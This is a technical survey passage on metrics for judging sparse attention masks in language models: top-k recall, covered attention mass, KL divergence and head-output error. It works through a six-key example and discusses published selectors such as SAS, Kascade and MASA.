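If a head spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 keys and $k = 100$, any 100 keys cover 1% of the weight. All the keys are tied, so the oracle top-100 is whichever 100 keys the software returns. A random mask of 100 keys therefore has an expected recall of 1%, although it covers as much weight as the oracle.

Real weights are rarely equal, but near-ties cause the same trouble, because a small error in the scores can swap many keys without much change in the covered mass. *LiteTopK* reports tightly bunched indexer scores in the first layer of GLM-5.2 with a million tokens of context, where most scores lie between 25 and 35 and scores of 45 or more are extremely rare. This doesn't show how close the ties are at the cut-off for dense attention, because these are indexer scores and the top 2,048 come from the thin upper end.

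Recall can also be misleading for heads that concentrate their weight on a few keys, because it counts every key in the oracle set equally. Deshmukh and colleagues found that on the MuSiQue question-answering dataset, the 256 heaviest keys held 95% of the attention weight in almost all heads of Llama-3.1-8B. If we score such a head with $k = 2{,}048$, the other 1,792 keys in the oracle set share at most 5% of the weight, or less than 0.003% each on average, but make up 87.5% of the recall score. A mask that kept the 256 heaviest keys and missed the other 1,792 would have a recall of 12.5% and a covered mass of at least 95%.

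The needle case study by Zan and colleagues has a milder version of this. Of the four layers they measured, layer 27 had the lowest overlap with the dense top 2,048, at 0.56, but its mask covered 97.9% of the weight. Layer 26 had a higher overlap, 0.62, but its mask covered 94.9%. The shared selection therefore works better in layer 26 by recall, but better in layer 27 by covered mass.

These problems make a mask look worse than it is, but attention sinks and nearby tokens can make it look better, because they are often among the heaviest keys and a selector can include them by position alone. The mask in Zan and colleagues' study always keeps the first 16 tokens and the 1,024 most recent ones. These make up 1,040 of its 2,048 keys, so position alone could account for up to 0.51 of the overlap. An interpretability claim about this mask needs to be based on the other 1,008 keys.

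Recall also counts every missed key equally. Masks B and C showed this on a small scale, and the effect is larger when $k$ is in the thousands. Missing the only token that contains the answer lowers recall at $k = 2{,}048$ by 0.05 percentage points, the same as missing a comma at rank 2,000.

### Repairs

One fix is to use the top-p set as the reference, so that $k$ varies with the query. This removes most of the noise for a concentrated head. With $p = 0.95$, the reference set for a typical head in Deshmukh and colleagues' test would have at most 256 keys. *Full Attention Strikes Back* also argues that top-p suits attention better than a fixed $k$, but for selecting keys rather than measuring recall.

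Diffuse heads remain a problem. In the head with 10,000 equal weights, the top-p set for $p = 0.9$ has 9,000 keys, so a mask of 100 keys can recall at most 1.1% of them. It helps to report this maximum, which is the mask's budget divided by the size of the top-p set, or 1 if the budget is larger.

One can remove sinks and nearby tokens from both the mask and the oracle, then compute recall on the top-k of the remaining keys. In the six-key example, removing the sink makes keys 2, 3 and 4 the new top-3, so C scores 3/3, while A and B score 2/3. This score rewards a mask for keeping the needle, but it doesn't show that C dropped the sink, so one should also report whether each mask keeps the sink.

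Chance level matters because recall is easy to get when the budget is a large part of the text. A simple correction puts the chance level, $k/n$, at zero and a perfect mask at one:

$$\text{corrected recall} = \frac{\text{recall} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

Zan and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.62 across their four layers, and Xiu and colleagues found about 0.60 for DeepSeek's indexer. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.34 in the first case and under 0.02 in the second, where the texts had 128,000 tokens. After correcting for chance, the scores are about 0.43 and 0.59. They still aren't strictly comparable, because Zan and colleagues averaged the weights over heads before ranking the keys, while Xiu and colleagues scored each head separately.

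Weighting the keys by attention avoids counting them all equally. For each head, *LatentIndex* divides the attention weight on the selected keys by the weight on that head's oracle top-k, then averages over heads. In the six-key example, A scores 1.00, B 0.99 and C 0.36. This separates B from C, but A still ranks first because the needle's weight is small. The measure is also closer to covered mass than to recall, and C scores low almost entirely because it misses the sink.

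Recall should be reported with the model and the budget (the number of keys kept), because both affect it. *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* compares its own selector with two others, Loki and FASA. With 256 keys on Llama-3.1-8B, Loki's recall is 36% and FASA's is 49%. On Gemma4-26B, Loki's is 68% and FASA's is 45%. Loki's recall on Llama rises to 52% with 2,048 keys. *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference* (2025) plots overlap against the budget, which is more useful than a figure at a single budget.

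Speed-oriented papers often rely on measures other than key recall. Zhang, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, speed up an indexer by searching only part of the text. They set the size of that search by a 95% target for attention mass rather than by recall, then check task scores. The average score over ten tasks stays within 0.08 points of the average from an exhaustive search.

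### Where a head looks

Recall compares positions, so it can support a claim about where a head attends. For example, one might claim that a mask contains most of the distant tokens that a certain head weights most heavily while the model is answering. Supporting this claim requires computing recall for the answer-time queries against that head's own dense weights and showing that the mask beats the random and window controls. Even then, recall is weak evidence about what information the head moves, because it doesn't take the values into account.

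If we already know which tokens matter, we can measure recall on those tokens alone. Zan and colleagues did something close to this. Their prompt had 78 nearly identical lines, each pairing a key string with a value string, and a question asking for the value on one line. In layer 26, the mask kept 58% of the tokens in that line for the question's queries, compared with an average of 22% across all lines outside the window. Within the line, it kept the key and value strings most often. This is better evidence that the selector found the relevant line than an overlap of 0.62 across 2,048 keys. However, all heads in the layer share the selection, so we can't use it to determine which of them reads that line.

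## Covered attention mass

Covered mass is the sum of the dense attention weights on the keys that a mask keeps. Top-k recall uses the weights only to rank the keys, but covered mass also uses their sizes, so each missed key costs exactly as much as its weight. For one query with kept keys $S$, the covered mass and the dropped mass $t$ are

$$\text{covered mass} = \sum_{j \in S} p_j, \qquad t = 1 - \sum_{j \in S} p_j$$

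Many papers call this score "attention recall", including *VSPrefill* and *Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference* uses the term for a count of keys, which is a form of top-k recall. The same mask can score 60% on one measure and 95% on the other, so it helps to check the formula before comparing figures.

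The denominator varies too. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) reports both "captured mass", the selected keys' share of all the attention weight, and an "attention mass ratio", which divides their weight by the weight on a reference set, as the measure in *LatentIndex* does. The two can differ widely in a diffuse head. In the head with 10,000 equal weights, any 100 keys have a captured mass of 1% and a ratio of 100%. A high ratio means that the selector did about as well as its budget allowed, even if the budget was far too small.

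### The distance between dense and sparse weights

Covered mass corresponds exactly to a total variation distance. The total variation distance between two sets of weights is half the sum of their absolute differences, which equals the largest difference in their total weight on any group of keys.

Renormalisation divides every kept weight by $1 - t$, so the weight on key $j$ rises by

$$\frac{p_j}{1-t} - p_j = \frac{t}{1-t}\,p_j$$

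The kept weights originally sum to $1 - t$, so their total rise is $t$. The dropped weights fall to zero, a total fall of $t$. Adding the two and halving gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t + t) = t$$

Covered attention mass helps with interpreting sparse estimates because it limits how far they can be from the dense values. If a mask covers 0.95 of a head's weight and the renormalised weights put 40% on the user's question, the dense weight on the question must be between 35% and 45%.

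The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from sparse to dense weights is just as simple. Every kept key has the same ratio $\hat p_j / p_j = 1/(1-t)$, and the sparse weights sum to one, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \sum_{j \in S} \hat p_j \log \frac{1}{1-t} = -\log(1-t)$$

The divergence in the other direction is infinite whenever $t > 0$, because the sparse weights are zero on some keys where the dense weights are positive.

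Tzachristas and colleagues prove both identities for top-k masks, but neither derivation depends on which keys are in $S$, so both hold for any kept set, including a random one. *CompKV* (2026) derives the KL identity for any non-empty set of blocks. Both identities require renormalisation and fail for methods that replace the dropped keys with a summary. *CompKV* adds an average weight for each dropped block, which never increases the divergence for a given set of kept blocks.

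For a single query, covered mass, total variation and this KL divergence each determine the other two. After averaging, the divergence can rank masks differently from the other two measures because the logarithm penalises very low coverage more. Suppose one mask covers 0.99 of the weight in one head and 0.20 in another, while a second mask covers 0.60 and 0.55. The first has the higher mean covered mass, 0.595 against 0.575, but also the higher mean divergence, 0.81 against 0.55. Mean divergence is therefore better for detecting a mask that fails badly in a few heads.

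Dropped mass also limits the error in the head output, though the limit depends on the value vectors.

### Scores with and without the sink

In the six-key example, the scores are:

| Mask | Covered mass | Dropped mass | KL divergence | Covered mass, sink excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = {1, 2, 3} | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 57.5% |
| B = {1, 2, 4} | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| C = {2, 3, 4} | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 75% |

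The last column leaves the sink out of both the kept weight and the total. The other five keys hold 0.40 of the weight, and mask C keeps 0.30 of that 0.40. Excluding the sink moves C from a distant last place to first. B still scores slightly below A, even though it keeps the needle, because the needle has less weight than key 3.

Real models have the same problem. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how much attention weight the 1,000 most common token types receive in several models. These types fill 64–68% of positions but get only 18–42% of the weight, since much of the rest goes to the first token. When this sink is excluded, their share of the weight is slightly above their share of positions. Covered mass can therefore understate the quality of a set of keys that omits the sink, as well as overstate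 the quality of a mask that includes it.

Experimental evidence also indicates that weight on a sink differs from weight on content. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Mistral-7B in which the weight that a head gave its sink was spread evenly over the last 64 keys. At the layers tested, this did more harm than switching off the head's output. A mask that covers 0.90 of the weight mostly by keeping the sink therefore captures little of the head's attention to content.

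If the sink holds 99% of a head's weight, the sink-excluded score describes only the remaining 1%, and the head probably writes very little for that query. A plain average over heads still counts this head as much as one that reads from many tokens. Reporting the average sink weight alongside both versions of covered mass makes such heads visible.

### How concentrated attention is

Sparse attention relies on a few keys holding most of the weight. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the top 256 keys held 95% of the weight in almost every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is good evidence of this for texts of moderate length. Their MuSiQue prompts averaged only 2,300 tokens, so 256 keys were about a tenth of the text. The exception was the first layer, where attention was much flatter. They kept that layer dense in their method and in the oracle test, where a few percent of the keys matched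 the dense score on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

Deshmukh and colleagues rely on covered mass throughout their method, Kascade. To choose the 5 layers out of 32 whose top-k keys the other layers reuse, they measured how much of each layer's top-k weight another layer's keys would capture. For most pairs of nearby layers, it was more than 98%. They scored each prompt by its worst token rather than the average over its tokens, which they found gave a more robust choice of layers.

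A reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.9% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when Kascade limited attention to a tenth of the keys. The model solved 50.4% with dense attention. It solved none when it could attend only to the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, although the window held three times as many keys as Kascade used. Choosing keys by attention weight can work well, even on a task with long chains of reasoning.

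It is less clear how many keys longer texts need. Tzachristas and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a query's scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a long text, the share of keys needed to keep the dropped mass at $\varepsilon$ is then about

$$\frac{k}{n} \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To cover 95% of the weight, a head needs 36% of the keys if $\sigma = 2$ and 9% if $\sigma = 3$. These shares don't depend on the length of the text. If a head needed 256 keys out of 2,300 and followed this model, it would need about 11,000 keys out of 100,000.

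*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) proves the same proportional growth for a wider range of score distributions, as long as the distribution stays stable as the text grows. Real heads can break this condition, for example by keeping a fixed share of their weight on a sink or by becoming more focused in longer texts. In *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026), the number of large weights grew more slowly than the text, so the proportional rule probably overestimates growth for many heads. But budgets fitted to texts of 4,000 tokens were still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 at 128,000, so it is safer to measure concentration at the length where the mask will be used.

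The concentration of attention also changes from token to token. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) plots the attention weight on the top-k keys as a model generates text and finds that it varies widely between steps. A budget that covers 95% of the weight on average can therefore cover much less at an important step.

### Is high mass necessary for accuracy?

Yang and colleagues call high covered mass "a necessary condition for preserving model accuracy", especially in long chains of reasoning where early mistakes affect everything that follows. Their method selects the keys with the highest attention weights in each head, merges these selections into one set for all heads, and reserves a quarter of the budget for recent tokens.

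A test on one AIME problem compared the new method with TidalDecode, an earlier one that selects keys separately for each head. The test used Qwen3-8B with a budget of about 4,000 keys and up to 32,000 generated tokens. TidalDecode covered about 75% of the attention weight, and a window of recent tokens plus the first tokens covered less than 65%. The new method covered more than either, and its coverage was highest when a quarter of the budget was reserved for recent tokens. All the settings that combined recent tokens with merged nominations solved the problem, while TidalDecode and the settings that used only one of the two failed.

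A single test problem is weak evidence, and "necessary" seems too strong given the accuracy results on the whole test. On AIME 2024, with the same model and about the same budget, TidalDecode scored 70.0%, compared with 74.5% for dense attention and 75.8% for the new method. If TidalDecode also covered about 75% of the attention weight on the other problems, dropping the remaining quarter lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points.

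The results in *VSPrefill* also suggest that a model can tolerate a fairly large loss of attention mass. On HotPotQA, another question-answering dataset, accuracy rose with covered mass and began to level off once coverage passed 50%. Above 90% coverage, accuracy was indistinguishable from the dense score. These thresholds come from one dataset, and a task that depends on a single token may need different thresholds.

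Once a mask avoids the worst failures, covering more attention mass may do little to improve task scores. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with methods that permanently delete all but 128 keys from memory. Four ways of choosing or adjusting the kept keys improved their own attention-based objectives by 8–57%, but none raised the LongBench score by more than 0.6 points over a standard method. Delaying the deletion by 16 tokens raised it by 2.0 points. Some of the four methods add weight to the surviving keys to make up for the deleted ones, which restores the amount of attention but not the deleted content.

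### Better answers with less mass

The clearest case of higher covered mass accompanying lower accuracy comes from *SAS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of training the same small selector on Qwen3 models whose own parameters stayed fixed. The usual way, used by the comparison method SeerAttention-R, is distillation, in which the selector in each layer learns to predict where the dense weights fall. SAS instead trains the selector on the model's next-token loss, so it learns to prefer blocks that help the model predict text.

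Top-k selection normally makes this impossible, because a small change in a selector's score usually leaves the chosen blocks unchanged and gives the training algorithm nothing to follow. During training, SAS therefore converts the scores to positive gates $g$ that sum to one over the earlier blocks, and adds their logarithms to the attention scores:

$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qK_S^\top + \log g_S\right)V_S$$

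Raising a block's gate gives its tokens more attention weight, so the next-token loss can show whether the extra weight helped. After training, the gates are removed and the model uses ordinary sparse attention over the top-scoring blocks.

On Qwen3-4B, SAS covered less attention weight than the distilled selector in almost all layers. Li and colleagues suspected that SAS might be choosing keys with larger values, so they also multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. SAS still covered less. Yet it scored much better on AIME 2024 with a budget of 2,048 tokens:

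| Model | Dense attention | Distilled selector | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.25 | 55.83 | 68.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.48 | 58.23 | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.91 | 63.65 | 77.76 |

The standard deviations for SAS are nearly 7 points, but the advantage is similar for all three models. It shrinks to 2–4 points when the budget doubles.

Li and colleagues attribute SAS's lower coverage to its training target, since distillation directly rewards matching the dense weights and SAS training does not. They suggest that SAS gives better answers because its layers complement one another, so that a block missed in one layer is available in another. To test this, they pooled the selected blocks from all layers and measured how many of the dense model's pooled top blocks each selector recovered. SAS had higher pooled recall at every text length and budget they plotted, though they give no figures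 in the text.

This is weak support for the explanation, because high pooled recall is easy to get by chance. A budget of 2,048 tokens covers 32 blocks of 64 tokens each. In a text of 32,768 tokens, a selector that picked 32 blocks at random in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers would pool about 90% of all blocks. Recall also doesn't penalize large pools, so a selector can raise its score just by choosing different blocks in different layers. Comparing both selectors with random selection, or at equal pool sizes, would be a better test.

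The distilled selector is closer than the SAS mask to the dense heads of Qwen3-4B in almost every layer, despite scoring 13 points lower. SAS can score higher without matching the dense heads because its training signal rewards whatever helps a sparse model predict text, including compensating in one layer for what another has lost. SAS is therefore the better choice here for someone who wants a fast model, while the distilled selector is better for finding out where the dense heads put their attention.

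SAS also loses some of dense attention's abilities. Li and colleagues trained new versions of both selectors on longer texts and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. At 32,000 tokens with the same budget, Qwen3-4B scored 79 with dense attention, 40 with SAS and 30 with distillation. Li and colleagues suspect summarising each block by pooling its keys blurs isolated facts.

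### High mass and missed facts

A mask can also cover most of the attention weight but miss the fact needed to answer a question. In *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, Ruiz Williams (2026) argues that this happens with a simple selector on Qwen2-0.5B. For each query, the selector keeps the first token, the 64 most recent tokens and two distant blocks of 16 tokens, 97 keys in all. It picks the blocks by comparing the query with the average key in each.

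On a text of 2,042 tokens, this mask covered 92.3%, 94.6% and 89.5% of the attention weight in the three layers measured. Picking the two blocks using the full dense weights would have added at most 0.2 percentage points. But on 45 prompts that asked for a fact hidden in the text, dense attention produced the right first token 27 times and the sparse version 8 times.

The mass and retrieval figures come from separate runs. Mass was measured on one text and in 3 of the model's 24 layers, while the retrieval prompts were up to 8,000 tokens long. A budget of 97 keys probably covers less mass in the longer prompts. The fairest comparison is with the 15 prompts of about 2,000 tokens, where dense attention succeeded 9 times and sparse attention 4 times, but nobody measured how much mass the mask covered when sparse attention failed. The results fit the claim that high mass is not enough for successful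 retrieval, but they don't demonstrate it on any single prompt.

The mass figures are also less impressive than they look, because the first token and the recent window alone held 69–85% of the attention weight and the two selected blocks added only 10–20 points. Ruiz Williams lists several possible causes for the failures, including poor block selection, too small a budget and the loss of important values, but hasn't yet separated them.

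In a third experiment, Ruiz Williams let the sparse model continue 15 texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens with four budgets, from 97 to 769 keys. All 60 of the 128-token continuations diverged from the dense model's within 43 tokens. This test is very strict, because choosing a different but almost equally likely word counts as a failure and changes everything after it. The differences were milder when measured by perplexity on the dense model's own continuations. With at least 193 keys, the median change was within 5% in seven of nine combinations of length and budget. Some individual results were much worse than the medians, however. On one 16,000-token text, perplexity rose by 9,877% with 97 keys, but by only 4.6% with 769.

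Ruiz Williams also proves that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same if the mask moves every token's final score by less than half the gap between the top two. Covered mass doesn't measure that gap, so dropping the same amount of mass can be harmless at one step and change the top choice at another.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the selection and measure the answers in the same system. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method that groups tokens into clusters and estimates which clusters matter. Replacing those estimates with true dense scores restored the accuracy of dense attention on one RULER task that hides a needle among many decoys, but made little difference on a harder version. The paper concludes that the effect of missing mass "depends on which tokens are missed". In a simpler experiment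 from *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, a model answers a question about a list of numbers. Removing one of the numbers raised the error much more than removing a random irrelevant token.

*Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (2026) gives an extreme example from a vision model that reconstructs scenes from several images. In this model, one small group of keys links matching points between images. Removing the group is catastrophic, even though it holds at most 10% of the attention weight and a mask without it could still cover 90%.

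When the relevant tokens are known, one can measure the attention weight on them directly. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) does this for blocks of tokens. For each group of heads that shares a selection, it calculates how much lower needle recall is with the model's selector than with selection by exact attention weight, then multiplies that difference by the weight on the needle's block. The product identifies the heads where poor selection loses the most attention to the needle. Selecting by exact weight brought the tested models close to dense accuracy within their normal text lengths, so it was a good reference at those lengths.

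The best mask by weight would be a bad reference in the six-key example. Mask A is already that mask, so the measured loss would be zero even though A omits the needle. Relative to the dense head, A loses all of the needle's 0.07 weight, while B and C lose none of it.

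## Head-output reconstruction error

Mask A ranks first by covered mass in the six-key example even though it misses the needle, because the formula for covered mass does not include value vectors. Output error compares a head's output vector under dense attention with its output vector under the mask, so the length and direction of every value vector affect the score.

### Three forms of the score

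For a dense output $o$ and a sparse output $\hat o$, papers use three related measures:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|\hat o - o\|}{\|o\|}, \qquad E = \frac{\|\hat o - o\|^2}{\|o\|^2}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\hat o \cdot o}{\|\hat o\|\,\|o\|}$$

The bars denote a vector's length. $E$, the normalised squared error, is the square of the relative error, so an $E$ of 0.05 means a relative error of about 0.22. Replacing the head output with zeros gives a score of 1 on both measures, so a score above 1 means that the mask's output is further from the dense output than zeros would be.

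Cosine similarity ignores length. A sparse output that points in the same direction as the dense output but is twice as long has a cosine of 1 and an $E$ of 1. Length matters because the layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so this head would contribute twice as much as it should.

Many papers divide the total squared error across all queries by the total squared length of their outputs, which gives more influence to queries with long outputs. Suppose one query has an output of length 10, another has an output of length 1, and both have an error of length 1. The pooled $E$ is 2/101, or about 0.02, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.505. When a head puts nearly all its weight on a sink, its dense output is so short that even a trivial error is large relative to it, so it helps to report the absolute error as well.

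### Dropped mass times distance

The renormalised error has a simple exact form. Let $t$ be the dropped mass and let $u$ be the weighted mean of the dropped values, $u = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \notin S} p_j v_j$. The sparse output $\hat o$ is already the weighted mean of the kept values, so the dense output is a mixture of the two means:

$$o = (1-t)\,\hat o + t\,u$$

$$o - \hat o = t\,(u - \hat o), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|o - \hat o\| = t\,\|u - \hat o\|$$

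The error equals the dropped attention mass times the distance between the mean dropped value and the mean kept value. Tzachristas and colleagues prove this for top-k masks, but the derivation doesn't depend on how the keys are chosen. *ClusterAttention* (Nordenram and Dittmann, 2026) and *Jet-QSparse* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) state the result for any set of kept keys.

In the six-key example, masks A and B drop almost the same mass, 0.17 and 0.18. But A drops the needle, which pulls the mean of its dropped values far from the mean of its kept values. The distance between the two means is 4.13 for A and 1.18 for B, so A's error is more than three times as large.

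The distance between two averages can't exceed the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. This gives the diameter bound:

$$\|o - \hat o\| \;\le\; t \cdot \max_{i \notin S,\; j \in S} \|v_i - v_j\|$$

Tzachristas and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the variance of the values under the dense weights, $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_p(v)}$. Neither bound helps much in comparing the masks in the example. The largest distance between a kept and a dropped value is about 10 for all three masks, and the variance doesn't depend on the mask, so both bounds rank the masks by dropped mass and put A ahead of B. For B, the diameter bound is 1.81, while the actual error is 0.21.

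This kind of bound is a more useful guarantee when $t$ is very small. One setting in Tang and colleagues' system lets each head drop 60% of its attention weight, or more when a separate limit on the number of blocks applies. At that level, the bound allows large output errors.

### All scores for the example

The table lists the scores for the three masks. The last row gives the relative error when the kept keys retain their dense weights.

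| Measure | A = {1, 2, 3} | B = {1, 2, 4} | C = {2, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the needle | no | yes | yes |
| Top-3 recall | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Top-3 recall, sink excluded | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Top-p set recall, p = 0.9 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Covered mass | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Covered mass, sink excluded | 57.5% | 55% | 75% |
| KL divergence | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Relative error | 0.91 | 0.27 | 2.18 |
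| Normalised squared error | 0.82 | 0.08 | 4.77 |
| Cosine | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Relative error, weights not rescaled | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Mask A's output is barely closer to the dense output than a vector of zeros would be. Relative error is the first measure in the table on which mask B does clearly better than mask A.

Mask C's error depends heavily on renormalisation. Because the mask drops the sink, renormalising the remaining weights makes the output 3.2 times too long, though its direction is almost exactly right. With the original weights, C has the smallest error of the three masks.

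### What renormalisation changes

If the kept keys retain their dense weights, the error is the missing contribution of the dropped keys, which has length $t\,\|u\|$. With renormalisation, the error has length $t\,\|u - \hat o\|$. Renormalising therefore lowers the error when the dropped values resemble the kept ones, and raises it when the dropped values are short or cancel out. More precisely, it helps when the component of $u$ in the direction of $\hat o$ is greater than $\|\hat o\|/2$.

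Renormalisation does harm mainly when the mask drops a sink, and it helps mainly in diffuse heads. In the head with 10,000 equal weights, a random mask that keeps 100 keys drops 99% of the weight. Without renormalisation, the output would be about a hundredth of the right length, and the error would be close to 99%. After renormalisation, the output is the average of a random sample of the values, which may be close to the full average.

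Most sparse attention programs renormalise, partly because they never compute the scores of the dropped keys and so can't calculate how much weight those keys held. The system in *Jet-QSparse* scores every key before choosing its blocks, but it still renormalises over the chosen ones.

### Ranking keys by their contribution

Interpretability researchers had already questioned raw attention weights before anyone applied the idea to long contexts. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds to the output:

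$$\text{contribution of key } j = \| p_j\, v_j W_O \|$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's block of the output matrix, so the measure applies to the vector that is added to the token's running state. They tested it on BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Commas, full stops and the special tokens that mark the start and the breaks between passages received large weights but contributed little. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors and the two largely cancelled.

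They also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a mask chosen by weight alone would not account for these differences in length.

Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stem*, turn the same product into a selector for long prompts. Taking the logarithm of weight times value length gives a score that a program can compute without exponentials:

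$$\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt d} + \log \|v_j\|$$

In the version they run, the second term has a coefficient of 0.2 and can't fall below zero, so a short value never lowers a key's score. They also reserve part of the budget for the first tokens and the recent window. Both choices make the selector less likely to drop a sink.

They justify the score by arguing that keeping the largest contributions minimises the error. This is a useful rule of thumb but not a theorem, because two large contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel, in which case dropping both would add no error. The formula they minimise also leaves the dense weights unscaled.

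In *Value-aware Approximate Attention*, Gupta and Berant (2021) look for the weighted average of at most $r$ value vectors that is closest to the dense output, using weights that can differ from the dense attention weights. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with $d$ entries can also be written as a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ of them. A head with 64-entry values therefore needs at most 65 keys to reproduce its output exactly, however long the text is. Finding those keys and weights requires the dense output, so the method serves as a reference point but does not save computation.

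In a test on a RoBERTa model that fills in missing words in texts of 4,096 tokens, dense attention gave an error rate of 24.2%. Keeping only the 65 heaviest keys raised it to 43.5%, while 65 keys chosen and weighted freely match the dense result by construction. That gap reflects both better keys and adjustable weights. Using a single key isolates the choice of key, because its weight has to be 1 in both cases. The heaviest key gave an error rate of 96.6%, and the key with the value closest to the dense output gave 88.6%. Choosing by output therefore helps, although the model is nearly useless with either key.

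Their small example also shows that ranking keys by weight, or by weight times value length, can select the wrong key. Three orthogonal value vectors have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and attention weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The third key ranks first on both measures, but keeping only that key gives a squared error of 3.79. Keeping only the first key, which ranks last on both, gives 2.49. These errors assume that the kept key's weight is renormalised to 1. If it retains its original weight, the squared errors are 0.55 for the third key and 1.93 for the first, so the usual ranking picks the right key.

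### MASA and its counterexample

The most direct attempt to select by output error is MASA (Matrix Approximation Sparse Attention), from October 2026. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values*, argue that existing selectors preserve large entries of the attention matrix when they should preserve its product with the values. With $A$ for the dense weights, $V$ for the stacked values and $M$ for the mask, their objective is

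$$\min_M \; \| A V - (M \odot A) V \|_F^2$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the mask and the weights, and the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all entries are added up. Keeping the largest weights would minimise this error if the value vectors all had length 1 and were orthogonal to one another. This is impossible in a long text, because at most 64 such vectors with 64 entries can be mutually orthogonal.

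Searching all masks is impractical, so MASA scores each candidate by how much the error would fall if it were the only thing kept. A candidate can be a block, a vertical line or a diagonal. If it contributes $C$ to the dense output $O$, its score is

$$\|O\|_F^2 - \|O - C\|_F^2 = 2\langle O, C\rangle - \|C\|_F^2$$

For a single key and query, this becomes $2 p_j \,(o \cdot v_j) - p_j^2 \|v_j\|^2$. A key scores well if its contribution points in the same direction as the dense output and doesn't overshoot it. The score therefore depends on the value's direction as well as its length. But it evaluates each candidate separately, so two blocks that carry the same information both get full credit.

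In practice, MASA approximates this formula. It uses the coarse attention map that the existing selector already computes, and it often clips or shrinks the longest value vectors so that a few outliers don't determine the ranking.

Wan and colleagues motivate the method with an example of two queries and two keys. The first key has nearly all the weight and a tiny value, and the second has little weight and a very long value:

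$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.98 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 100 & 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

Keeping the first key gives a relative error of 98%, and keeping the second gives 3%, although the first has 66 times as much weight. These figures apply to the objective above, which leaves the dense weights unscaled.

With renormalisation, the ranking reverses because whichever key remains gets a weight of 1. Keeping only the first key still gives an error of about 98%, but keeping only the second increases its weight from 1% or 2% to 100%, and the error rises to about 6,080%. The first key acts as a sink here, and removing it has the same effect as in mask C. Wan and colleagues note that the programs that run the sparse attention may normalise in their own way, but the score in their paper doesn't account for this.

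A score can include renormalisation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, rank blocks of keys by an estimate of the damage from deleting each one. For a block with total weight $a$ and mean value $\mu$, the score is

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^2 \|\mu - o\|^2$$

Setting $t = a$ and $u = \mu$ in the factorisation shows that this is exactly the squared output error after deleting that block alone and rescaling the rest. It measures the distance from the block's mean value to the dense output, not the length of that mean, so a sink with a value of zero can score highly.

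Treating each key as its own block, these rules choose all three masks from the six-key example:

| Ranking rule | Top three keys | Relative error | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 1, 2, 3 (mask A) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weight × value length | 2, 3, 4 (mask C) | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| MASA's single-key score | 2, 3, 4 (mask C) | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| Deletion cost | 1, 2, 4 (mask B) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

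Of the 20 possible masks with three keys, C has the smallest error without renormalisation and B has the smallest error with it. The score should therefore use the same normalisation as the program that will run the mask. Forcing the mask to keep the first tokens, as many selectors do, avoids the worst mismatches.

### Measured errors

Wan and colleagues also measured output error directly, and this test does include the renormalisation that each program applies. For each model, they used 208 RULER prompts of 64,000 tokens (16 from each of 13 tasks) and aimed to keep 10% of the links. Dense and sparse attention received the same queries, keys and values. They computed $E$ before the output matrix in eight layers chosen in advance, and averaged it over layers and prompts.

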